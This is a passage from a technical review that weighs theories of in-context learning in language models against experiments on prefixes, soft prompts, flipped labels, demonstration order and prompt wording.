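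Jiao and colleagues also claim that worked steps make the error shrink faster as demonstrations are added. They assume that any two chains of tasks compatible with the prompt differ in at least $K$ steps, so each demonstration provides $K$ pieces of evidence against a wrong chain instead of one. The error from choosing the wrong chain then shrinks roughly as $\rho^{mK}$ instead of $\rho^m$, where $m$ is the number of demonstrations and $\rho$ measures how ambiguous each step is. With $\rho=0.5$ and four demonstrations, this factor is 0.06 for $K=1$ and 0.0002 for $K=3$.

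But their bound has another term, for the mismatch between pretraining documents, which each follow a single task, and chains that switch tasks. This term is the size of the mismatch divided by the probability of the entire prompt, or by something smaller. If each token of a 100-token prompt has a probability of 0.1, the prompt's probability is $10^{-100}$, and the term exceeds 1 unless the mismatch is below $10^{-100}$. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound above 1 on their difference rules nothing out. Adding demonstrations makes the prompt less probable and the term larger. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for unfamiliar chains, which chain-of-thought is supposed to make possible.

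The earlier bound of Tong and colleagues has a comparable weakness. It multiplies the error of each step by about $e^{L^2}$, where $L$ measures how sharply the error can change between the test prompt and the nearest pretraining prompts. For $L=3$, this factor is already about 8,000.

None of these results covers the simplest form of chain-of-thought, in which the user asks the model to think step by step but gives no example steps. The model must then choose the steps itself, whereas the theories assume that the plan is given or can be inferred from demonstrations. The theories also leave out the extra computation that writing steps makes possible, which would help even if the model already knew the task.

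### Instruction tuning and human preferences

All the theories above concern pretraining, but the models most people use have had further training. According to *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), a base model can solve new tasks from a few examples but cannot follow arbitrary instructions. This fits Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments, in which base models learned more from tosses than from a sentence stating the coin's bias.

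Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of an instruction $I$ and a completion $C$. Its loss, given in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), is the negative log-likelihood of the completion,

$$-\ln p_\theta(C\mid I).$$

Instruction tuning uses the pretraining loss on a different kind of text, so the latent-task model can at least describe its effect. On the web, the line "Summarise this article" might appear in a list of exercises or a complaint about homework, so a summary may not follow. Suppose a base model gives a 5% probability to a summary following, and tuning raises this to 95%. The log-odds of a summary then rise by ln(19 × 19) = 5.9 nats, about as much as from twelve demonstrations worth 0.5 nats each.

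In terms of the sum of log-odds, tuning could produce this change by making the instruction stronger evidence for summarising, by raising the prior for carrying out requests in general, or both. Arora and colleagues' fits to language models are evidence for a change in priors, but the fits used models' responses to demonstrations of a behaviour, not to instructions.

Generalisation to new tasks is harder to explain. Natural Instructions, one of the tuning datasets, covers 61 tasks, far fewer than people ask for. Yet instruction-tuned models such as FLAN also improved on tasks outside their tuning data, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). A table of probabilities $p(i\mid t)$ can explain better performance only on the pairs in the table. One could add a broad latent task, "text in which the reply does what the request asks", and let tuning raise its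 prior. But the model would still need to work out what an unfamiliar request asks for, and the theory doesn't explain how.

Training on human preferences fits the framework less well. It typically estimates a reward $R$ from people's choices between answers, then adjusts the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

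$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid z)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(y\mid z)\,e^{R(z,y)/\kappa}.$$

This resembles Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of a log-likelihood. If answers that follow the instruction receive one point more than the others and $\kappa$ is 0.2, their log-odds rise by 5 nats, the same increase that ten demonstrations produce in the example. However, the reward applies to answers, not tasks, and people may also prefer an answer because it is polite or cautious. The new model is no longer trained to match the probabilities of any body of text, so the argument that a low prediction loss implies inference about a hidden task does not apply to it.

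Latent-task theories that derive the effects of either kind of training are hard to find. This also makes the experiments on Qwen3 harder to interpret, because some of them used instruction-tuned versions. Tong and colleagues attribute how such a model weighs a misleading instruction against demonstrations to what appeared together in pretraining, but instruction tuning may have changed how the model weighs them.

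## How far a prompt can change what a fixed transformer computes

Instruction tuning and preference training change a model's weights, but a user can change only the prompt. It therefore matters which behaviours prompts can produce with the weights fixed. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, relate this question to control theory, the study of which states an operator can steer a system into.

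How far a prompt can change what a fixed transformer computes depends on the kind of prompt. An ordinary text prompt consists of tokens. A *soft prompt* replaces the tokens' embeddings with trained vectors that need not correspond to any word. A *prefix* puts trained vectors at the first positions of every layer. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), training only the input vectors gave much worse results than training a full prefix. Any text prompt can be written as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix, so the limits on what a prefix can do also apply to soft prompts and text.

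A prompt of trained vectors, called soft tokens, can select more behaviours in a fixed transformer than a prompt of the same number of words. With a vocabulary of ten words, a one-word prompt can select at most ten behaviours, but there are $10^{10}$ ways to assign a one-word answer to each one-word input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, built a transformer in which a single soft token can select any of these assignments, because its coordinates encode the answer to every input. They also tested the pretrained model LLaMA-7B. Using its 32,000 tokens one at a time as the prompt produced 24,426 different completions, while an incomplete search over single soft tokens found 46,812.

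### What a prefix does to one attention layer

Petrov and colleagues also proved a limit. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ of the content, meaning the text after the prefix, and let $t_i$ be the resulting weighted sum of values. Now put one prefix vector with value $v_0$ in front. It adds a term to the softmax total but leaves the content's own scores alone. If the prefix receives a share $a_i$ of the attention, then

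$$\alpha'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = a_i v_0 + (1-a_i)\,t_i.$$

The prefix reduces the attention on every content token by the same fraction, so the output shrinks and moves towards $v_0$, which doesn't depend on the content.

Take the head from the beginning of the report, which attends to a "foo", a "bar" and the final arrow with scores 2, 1 and 0 and values +1, −1 and 0. Add a prefix with score 3 and value −2:

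| | "foo" | "bar" | Arrow | Prefix | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without the prefix | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | – | 0.42 |
| Attention with the prefix | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.644 | −1.14 |

The prefix has reversed the output, which now favours "bar". But the head still attends 2.7 times as much to "foo" as to "bar", and no prefix can change that ratio, although fine-tuning can because it changes the matrices that produce the attention scores.

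A longer prefix adds a weighted average of several values, and the weights can differ between content tokens. However, these weights hardly varied with the input in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined.

The result holds exactly only for a layer whose content vectors the prefix has not already altered, such as the first. The vector that the first layer adds to a token can change how much attention that token receives in the next layer. Fine-tuning can do more because it can change how any two tokens interact. The proof also assumes that the prompt comes before the content. An instruction placed after a document can attend to the document, so the instruction's vectors in later layers depend on the document.

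*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for single-layer transformers with fixed weights. No soft prompt can make them fit certain datasets in which two examples share a token, because the prompt cannot set that token's output independently in each example.

### What prefixes taught small transformers

To see what this means in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of ten digits and then trained prefixes for various tasks:

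| Tasks in pretraining | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Any one of these | 90–98% |
| The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each digit by how often it occurs | 1% |

Full fine-tuning reached 85% on sorting in descending order, so the network could learn the task. Without a prefix, the model trained on four tasks did each about a quarter of the time, since nothing in the input indicated which one to do. The prefix selected a task by adding a vector to the attention output, much as a function vector does in a language model. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach new ones.

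The counting task is the most informative failure. Training a small change to the MLP weights gave 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters got 0%, so a lack of parameters alone doesn't explain why the prefix failed. But the successful change left every attention weight matrix as it was, so the task did not require new ones. Changing the MLPs alters the inputs to later attention layers, and a prefix can do that too, though less flexibly. The theorem about one layer therefore doesn't explain this failure by itself, and a failed training run doesn't prove that no suitable prefix exists.

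Petrov and colleagues predicted that in-context learning would fail at translation into a language the model had never seen, even with many translated pairs in the prompt. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), cites a later test on Kalamang, a language with a single grammar book. With parts of the book in the prompt, large commercial models came close to human performance. Later work found that the models relied on the book's translated examples and made little use of its grammar explanations. This counts against the prediction, which was about translated examples, although the models may already have had a general skill of translating from examples.

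### Transformers built to be programmed

The limit on prefixes applies to how content tokens attend to one another, not to how they attend to the prompt. In Gao and Gao's work, attention to the prompt finds the right label among the demonstrations. Petrov's thesis describes trying to find two functions that no single transformer could compute under different prompts, but the opposite turned out to be provable.

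According to *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by the same three researchers, one attention head can approximate any smooth function, given suitable fixed weights and the right prefix. The prefix serves as a table of the function. Each prefix vector's key represents a point, and its value represents the function's output there. The input attends mostly to the nearest points, and the head averages their values, which is the kernel smoothing described earlier.

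Suppose the table stores the points 0, 1 and 2 with values 0, 1 and 4, and similarity follows the exponential kernel used there, with $\sigma = 0.3$. The head then approximates $x^2$. It outputs 1.01 for the input 1, and 2.5 for the input 1.5, where the correct value is 2.25. Adding a fourth entry at 1.5, with value 2.25, improves the second output to 2.33. If the values are 0, −1 and −2 instead, the same head approximates $-x$. With the weights fixed, a new function requires a new table, and greater precision requires a longer table and a smaller $\sigma$, which larger key vectors can provide.

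Petrov calls a model with this property a *universal in-context approximator*. The definition fixes the weights first, and the same weights must then work for every function in the class at every level of precision. The thesis proves that recurrent networks, including LSTMs, can have the property too.

These prompts are custom-made vectors. In Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, the prompt contains ordinary demonstrations, with inputs and noisy outputs of an unknown function $f$. The construction starts from a fixed set of $n$ features that can approximate every function in the class:

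$$f(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k\,\phi_k(x).$$

The weights encode the features $\phi_k$, and the layers compute the coefficients $c_k$ from the demonstrations. The error bound becomes small if there are many demonstrations, enough features for the complexity of the class, and many more layers than features. This result extends the regression results well beyond linear functions, though it uses sigmoid attention instead of softmax.

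Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting can be *Turing-complete*. They constructed one finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given a prompt that encodes a program for it. The programs run on a simple machine that reads and writes zeros and ones on two tapes. This program, for example, flips a single bit:

1. If the cell contains 1, jump to instruction 4.
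2. Write 1.
3. If the cell contains 1, jump to instruction 5.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The transformer runs a program by writing a chain of thought that records each step. For example, if the tape cell contains 1, the record is "jump three ahead, write 0, halt". The model has no separate memory for the tapes, so it reconstructs their state from the record at every step. Programs and records share a vocabulary of 23 tokens.

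A finite network can compute infinitely many functions without storing them because the prompt supplies the program, much as a processor runs programs it does not store. In theory the overhead is modest, since a computation of $t$ steps takes at most on the order of $t \log t$ steps of chain-of-thought. But the proof replaces softmax with attention only to the highest-scoring position, and the numbers inside the network need more digits as the computation gets longer.

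These results do not show that a language model is programmable in the same sense. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights to make an interpreter for their 23-token language, and there is no particular reason to expect pretraining on text to produce one. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a review, notes that approximation guarantees for prefixes do not imply that the prefixes can be learned in practice. Petrov leaves open whether gradient descent can find a universal in-context approximator and whether models pretrained on internet text are such approximators.

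Hsu and Lai prove that one softmax attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function that doesn't change too abruptly, if it receives the right soft prompt. They construct the prompt by solving linear equations that make the attention scores match those of kernel smoothing. The prompt can be long. For a function of bounded slope on a ten-dimensional space, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many prompt vectors. The theorem weakens universality as an explanation of in-context learning, because a property that an untrained layer already has cannot be what pretraining adds.

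### Prompts as evidence for a Bayesian predictor

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained network and assumes that pretraining has made it a good Bayesian predictor. A text prompt then acts as extra evidence, so how far it can change the network's predictions depends on which posteriors such evidence can produce.

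Their example is a network pretrained on coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its predictions should follow the earlier formula, $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose we want it to predict tosses of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of six tosses with one head gives a prediction of 2/8, or 25%, but three more heads would raise it to 45%. A prompt of 1,000 tosses with 200 heads gives 20%, and three more heads hardly change it.

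In general, if the target is a single task to which pretraining gave some prior probability, a long enough text prompt can make an ideal predictor nearly optimal for it. Genewein and colleagues identify two kinds of target for which this may be impossible. One is a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture. (A coin with a bias that happened not to occur in training would not count.)

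The other is a mixture of tasks. Suppose each new sequence comes from one of two coins, with 20% or 80% heads, chosen at random. The best predictor should stay undecided at first and then quickly settle on one of the two. No sequence of tosses puts the network in that state, because from an even prior the posterior always has a single peak. A balanced prompt makes matters worse by convincing the network that the coin is fair:

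| Heads in a row so far | Best prediction for the two coins | Network without a prompt | After a prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 92% | 54% |

Genewein and colleagues tested this on an LSTM and a transformer with one attention layer, both pretrained on sequences of 100 tosses. They tuned six-position prompts on sequences of 50 tosses and measured the predictions over 200 tosses. For text prompts, they could try all 64 combinations of heads and tails.

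For the single coin, the best of the 64 prompts fell short of the optimum, but a soft prompt of the same length reached it in both networks. For the mixture of two coins, soft prompts helped, but no prompt reached the optimum, even when the soft prompts were extended to 25 positions. Changing all the weights did reach it. *LoRA*, which trains small low-rank changes to the weights, also reached it in the transformer.

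The networks' activations suggest why soft prompts can do more than real tosses. The activations mainly encode the number of tosses seen and the ratio of heads to tails, and six real tosses can change them only by a limited amount. Trained vectors can push the activations into states that no six tosses produce, without disrupting later predictions. The Bayesian theory doesn't cover this effect because it applies only to prompts made of tokens.

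Soft prompts also worked on an untrained transformer, bringing it close to the optimum for both the random coins and the mixture. But its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 tosses used for tuning, and soft prompts had little effect on an untrained LSTM. The transformer result agrees with Hsu and Lai that trained vectors can get useful computation out of random attention. It also gives a reason to doubt that a soft prompt's success shows the model already had the skill.

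The limit on mixtures depends on the prior. If pretraining used only the two coins in question, a balanced prompt would leave both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues also consider Solomonoff's predictor, an idealised mixture of all computable sources of data. For any computable distribution, some prompt can bring its predictions arbitrarily close to that distribution, though the prompt may have to be very long. The Bayesian view is therefore compatible with programmable transformers. On this view, Qiu and colleagues' network has the single task of running whatever program the prompt contains. Whether a language model has a similar task depends on its pretraining, and it is hard to say which tasks are new to the model when nobody can list the ones in its pretraining mixture.

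### Finding a text prompt that works

Prompts made of ordinary text have their own limit because there are only finitely many of a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token can carry at most 15.6 bits, so specifying an arbitrary set of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions takes at least 65 tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, that no fixed transformer can solve every possible task by prompting if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with that of the longest answer.

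They also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. To do this, they convert 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a transformer and a task for which finding a suitable prompt amounts to solving the puzzle. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find the best prompt for every transformer and task. This is a worst-case result, so it is consistent with people finding good prompts for language models.

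A further theorem shows that a transformer that fails a task without a prompt still fails, with high probability, when given a prompt much shorter than the task. Another shows that a prompt much longer than the task makes the transformer give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token. Neither theorem describes everyday use of language models well, since one line of instructions often makes a large difference and answers still depend on the query after dozens of demonstrations. A more practical result is that a prompt chosen for its performance on sample queries should also work on new ones if, roughly, the number of samples exceeds the prompt's length. Longer prompts require more samples because there are more possible prompts to choose from, and so more chances that one fits the samples by luck.

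### Fine-tuning data as a prompt

*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (Sharma, 2025) presents a proof that putting the fine-tuning examples in the original model's prompt can reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour to any desired accuracy. The proof assumes unlimited context and computation, access to the fine-tuning data, and Turing completeness.

The last assumption is the weak point, because theorems on Turing completeness show that some weights can simulate any program, while Sharma needs this to be true of the original model's particular weights. Even if it were, a prompt that makes the model run the right program need not resemble a list of fine-tuning examples. To connect the two kinds of prompt, Sharma assumes that in-context learning behaves like Bayesian inference and generalises well from the examples.

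Sharma also estimates how many examples are enough. To match the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities in $m$ contexts to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, the number is of the order of

$$\frac{mV}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{m}{\delta},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. For one context, 50,000 tokens, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 15 million examples, far too many for the context of a million tokens that Sharma gives as a practical case. A version for limited contexts, which selects examples similar to the query, still needs about 300,000 for answers of 100 tokens.

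These formulas give the number of samples a statistician would need to estimate the fine-tuned model's probabilities. They do not show that the original model would make that estimate from its prompt. Sharma represents any failure to do so with a separate error term, $\eta$, and assumes it is small. The size of $\eta$ determines whether a prompt can replace fine-tuning, but the theorem gives no way to calculate it for a real model.

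## How the models fare against observed effects of labels, order and format

### Random and flipped labels

If a model learned its rule from the input-label pairs in the prompt, wrong labels should greatly reduce its performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 demonstrations each and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. Across 26 datasets, performance typically dropped by 0–5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text usually lowered performance by 3–16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5–16 points when answers were scored in the ordinary way. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the prompt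 is laid out.

Part of the result arises because several of the models, with ordinary scoring, did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

The latent-task theory can accommodate random labels because, as in the proof by Wies and colleagues, the inputs can supply enough evidence to make up for wrong labels. But a task with reversed labels, which calls good reviews "negative", has the same inputs as the ordinary task, so the two can be distinguished only by their labels.

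Suppose the ordinary task is 1,000 times as common in pretraining, which gives it a prior advantage of 6.9 nats, and 90% of labels follow the task's rule under either task. Each reversed label then favours the reversed task by ln 9 = 2.2 nats, so four of them outweigh the prior. If only 60% of labels follow the rule, each reversed label adds 0.4 nats, and 18 are needed. Random labels cancel out on average, so the ordinary task remains more probable. The theory therefore implies that enough reversed labels should outweigh the prior, but it does not specify how many a real model would need.

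In the experiments of Jerry Wei and colleagues, with 16 demonstrations per class, reversing all the labels took the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, measured against the true labels. The original GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version never went clearly below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that tuning a model on prompts with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability. (Instruction tuning does not always remove it, since text-davinci-002 was itself an instruction-tuned model.)

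The latent-task theory can accommodate all this with suitable priors, but it did not predict that model size would matter, because it assumes a perfectly fitted model. Gao and Gao's measurements describe the effect of size better. Across their four Qwen models, the influence of the demonstrations grew faster with size than the influence of word meanings did, but the measurements don't explain why.

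Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the answer depends on the inputs and labels in the prompt but not on how they are paired, whereas in task learning the pairing matters. They measured recognition with random labels and learning with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols as labels, on 16 datasets and three families of models.

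Recognition hardly improved with model size or more demonstrations, and even models with 350 million parameters scored 5–10 points above guessing. Learning improved with both. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with normal ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be mapping the arbitrary labels back to concepts from pretraining, which would make "learning" an advanced kind of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. This roughly fits Gibson and colleagues' race between circuits, though they studied Markov chains rather than text.

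Tests on newer small models give mixed results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the reversed label on 51.6% of IMDB film reviews and 52.6% of SST-2 sentences. This is close to chance, so the demonstrations weakened the labels' usual meanings without replacing them, much as they had in GPT-3. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested could learn reversed labels on tasks about a given text. Models built on attention gained the most from extra demonstrations, but the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2, which has no attention, could also learn reversed labels, so attention heads alone cannot fully explain this ability.

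*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) comes closest to predicting the size of an effect. It models how a language model's belief changes with the number of demonstrations and with steering, which means adding a vector to the activations. On financial news with reversed sentiment labels, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the language model's behaviour on held-out data. The language model needed many more demonstrations to reverse labels than to adopt a persona, as a strong prior would imply. However, the formula works only after being fitted to each language model's behaviour.

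### Reweighting known tasks and shifting them

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, derive both recognition and learning from a single prior. In their model, pretraining tasks are noisy linear rules that fall into groups. Each group has a typical slope and typical inputs, and its individual tasks scatter around these. With one-dimensional inputs, the Bayesian answer to a query $x$ is

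$$\hat y = x\sum_m \tilde\pi_m\,\tilde w_m, \qquad \tilde w_m = \frac{w_m + \delta\sum_i x_i y_i}{1+\delta\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Here $\tilde\pi_m$ is the posterior probability of group $m$, $w_m$ is its typical slope before any demonstrations, and $\delta$ is the variance of slopes within a group divided by the variance of the label noise. Demonstrations *reweight* the groups by changing $\tilde\pi_m$, and they *shift* each group's slope towards the one that fits the prompt. If $\delta$ is zero, the slopes stay fixed and the formula becomes the recall predictor that Raventós and colleagues used. If there is only one group, the formula becomes ridge regression.

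When $\delta$ is small, reweighting happens first. Suppose groups A and B are equally common, with slopes and inputs both around 1 in A and both around −1 in B. In the prompt, every input, including the query, is 1 and every label is −1, so the inputs match A and the slope matches B. Let each input favour A by about 0.5 nats and each label favour B by about 0.2 nats, with somewhat diminishing returns, and let $\delta$ be 0.02.

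| Demonstrations | Weight on A | Slope of A | Answer | Squared error if −1 is right | Squared error if +1 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.54 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.85 | 0.52 | 2.32 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 2.51 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 98% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 2.21 | 0.26 |
| 64 | over 99% | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| 256 | over 99% | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.11 | 2.80 |

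If the labels in the prompt are what the user wants, the error rises until about eight demonstrations and then falls. The predictor first retrieves the wrong group because the inputs look like group A's, and it needs many more demonstrations to move that group's slope to −1. Lin and Lee call this *early ascent* and prove that it must occur when $\delta$ and the matching ratio for the inputs are small enough and the most misleading group gives a worse answer than the predictor gives without demonstrations.

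If the labels are biased and the user wants +1, the same answers improve up to about eight demonstrations, because even badly labelled examples help retrieve A. They then get worse as the predictor begins to fit the bias.

GPT-3 had already shown early ascent on LAMBADA, where it scored 76.2% without demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues attributed a similar dip in their own data to the unnatural format, and the LAMBADA scores alone don't show whether the format or retrieval of the wrong task caused the drop. An example from GPT-3.5 fits retrieval of the wrong task better. The prompt gave "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?" The model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, having retrieved question answering instead of translation.

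The harm from biased labels at large numbers of demonstrations was a real prediction, and it went against the evidence of the time, since Min and colleagues had found only small and steady losses from random labels. Lin and Lee tested it by giving GPT-4 demonstrations of a biased version of addition:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, if ordinary addition is right | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
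| Error, if biased addition is right | 100% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

Two demonstrations with wrong answers made GPT-4 much better at ordinary addition, but sixteen made it worse than it was with none. When the random-label experiment was repeated with longer prompts, using models with longer contexts, the error with random labels began to rise, as predicted. The two-mode model correctly predicts the shape of these curves but not where they turn, because that depends on $\delta$ and on the distances between groups, and nobody has measured either for text.

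### Prompts that show only one label

Random labels still show the model every possible answer. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested demonstrations that all had the same label. The prompts asked for "dog" or "cat" after a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks". All eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and the query described a dog. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of these queries right, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. The three smallest were close to 50% even with balanced labels, so the clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to 0%. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog", it got 42% right.

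In another test, the labels came from five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb). Four models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this is inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' theory because a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative and rely on meaning instead.

That conclusion seems too strong. Eight labels from a small set are good evidence that the next one will come from the same set. In these prompts, three of the words occurred twice and two occurred once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard estimate of the probability that the next label will be new, is the number of words seen once divided by the total number of labels, or 2/8. That would leave 75% for the five words, which is more than the models gave them, and 25% for the rest of the vocabulary, including "dog". Bayes' rule would also produce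 the sharp change between seven and eight "cat" labels, because a single "dog" refutes the rule "always answer cat".

Other models are equally consistent with the result. Gao and Gao's readers copy labels from the prompt, so they cannot output a label that is missing from it. Likewise, one gradient step from zero adds nothing to the logit of a class with no demonstrations. None of these accounts predicts the 42–67% figure.

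Evidence from inside the models favours a copying mechanism. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the right answer from layers 9–11 almost every time, whatever the labels in the prompt, but by layer 14 the wrong label had replaced it. In Pythia-1B, transplanting attention activations from a correctly labelled prompt at three of the 16 layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, almost exactly its value in that prompt.

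### The order of the demonstrations

In most of the mathematical models, the order of the demonstrations cannot matter, because the models combine independent demonstrations by multiplying likelihoods or adding up terms, and neither operation depends on order. A learner that treats demonstrations as exchangeable should therefore give the same answer however they are arranged in the prompt.

Real models are sensitive to order, as the failures on the martingale test and the swings of 10–40 points on GINC showed. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites a proof by Egressy and Stühmer that a language model can be made indifferent to order, but only by replacing both the position encodings and the rule that each position attends only to earlier ones.

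*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports the largest recent measurement of how much the order of demonstrations matters. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine artificial tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. Shuffling the same demonstrations changed average accuracy only slightly, contrary to many earlier reports. But the shuffled condition averages over many orders, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy differs between the best and worst orders.

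Prompt length may account for some of the disagreement. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* studied prompts with up to thousands of demonstrations and found that shuffling matters less in long prompts than in short ones. The fading memory that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin tosses would not predict this. Their $\gamma$ of 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B gives the predictor an effective memory of about eight tosses, so shuffling a thousand should matter about as much as shuffling fifty. Xie and colleagues' theory fits the finding better, since the influence of order disappears in the limit of many demonstrations. Gao and Gao's brakes, the heads that suppress the latest label, would also reduce the effect of order, but no model predicts how large that effect is.

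### Wording and layout

*The Illusion of Replacement* cites an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues that varied only the wording used to describe a graph, keeping the graph, the question and the language model the same. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 points, depending on the task.

De Wynter replaced the words in the instructions with random words and left the demonstrations intact. This lowered the average score across tasks from 57% to 32% for GPT-4 Turbo, from 56% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 48% to 44% for Mixtral. The drop was largest with few demonstrations and nearly disappeared with many.

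Most theories of in-context learning do not cover the effect of wording because their prompts contain only inputs and labels. Tong and colleagues prove that, in the latent-task model with instructions, a template's influence generally falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, so this model does predict the recovery. But it cannot predict how many points a particular wording adds or removes, since that would require knowing how often pretraining paired those words with each task.

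Some of the improvement from adding demonstrations has little to do with the task. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as wrong, which is partly why prompts with two demonstrations and no instructions often scored worst. On one maze task with two possible answers, such prompts averaged 9%, while guessing would give 50%. With a hundred demonstrations, the average rose to 77%.

### Hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

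Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight demonstrations. But with longer contexts, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that accuracy keeps rising with thousands of demonstrations on many datasets with large label sets. Selecting the examples most similar to the query worked very well in short prompts, but its advantage shrank as prompts grew. Fine-tuning needed more data than prompting.

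Missing labels explain part of this. With 100 equally common labels, 100 random demonstrations omit any given label with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. More than a third of queries would therefore have a correct label that the prompt doesn't contain, and Liu's results suggest that models can do very badly on such queries. With 500 demonstrations, the share falls below 1%.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* attributes the gains from longer prompts to attention to similar examples rather than to learning a task. Kernel smoothing would predict this, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a close match for the query. A Bayesian learner choosing from a short list of tasks would stop improving much sooner, although one with a broad prior would not.

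### De Wynter's test of learning

De Wynter set out to determine whether in-context learning is really learning. The tasks used strings of arbitrary symbols, mazes and lists of operations to limit how much a model could rely on its knowledge of language. Prompts contained up to 100 demonstrations, and average accuracy mostly peaked at 50–100. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled one test example in twenty to expose memorised answers, so a model that had learned the task could score at most 95%.

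| Task | Best average of the language models | Best traditional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check the balance of a vending machine | 81% | 84% |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 80% | 95% |
| Check a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Decide whether one string reverses another | 61% | 72% |

The traditional methods (nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network) had an advantage over the language models because they had a training set of 2,000 examples, but many of the best prompts also described the task in words. When the language models had to calculate the vending machine's balance instead of checking it, they averaged 16% at best, and extra demonstrations hardly helped.

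GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high when every demonstration had a negative label as with the usual mixture of labels, which seems to conflict with Liu's result. The prompts specified the output format, which may have revealed the missing label anyway. GPT-4o is also presumably much larger than Liu's models. No theory of in-context learning explains which of these differences matters.

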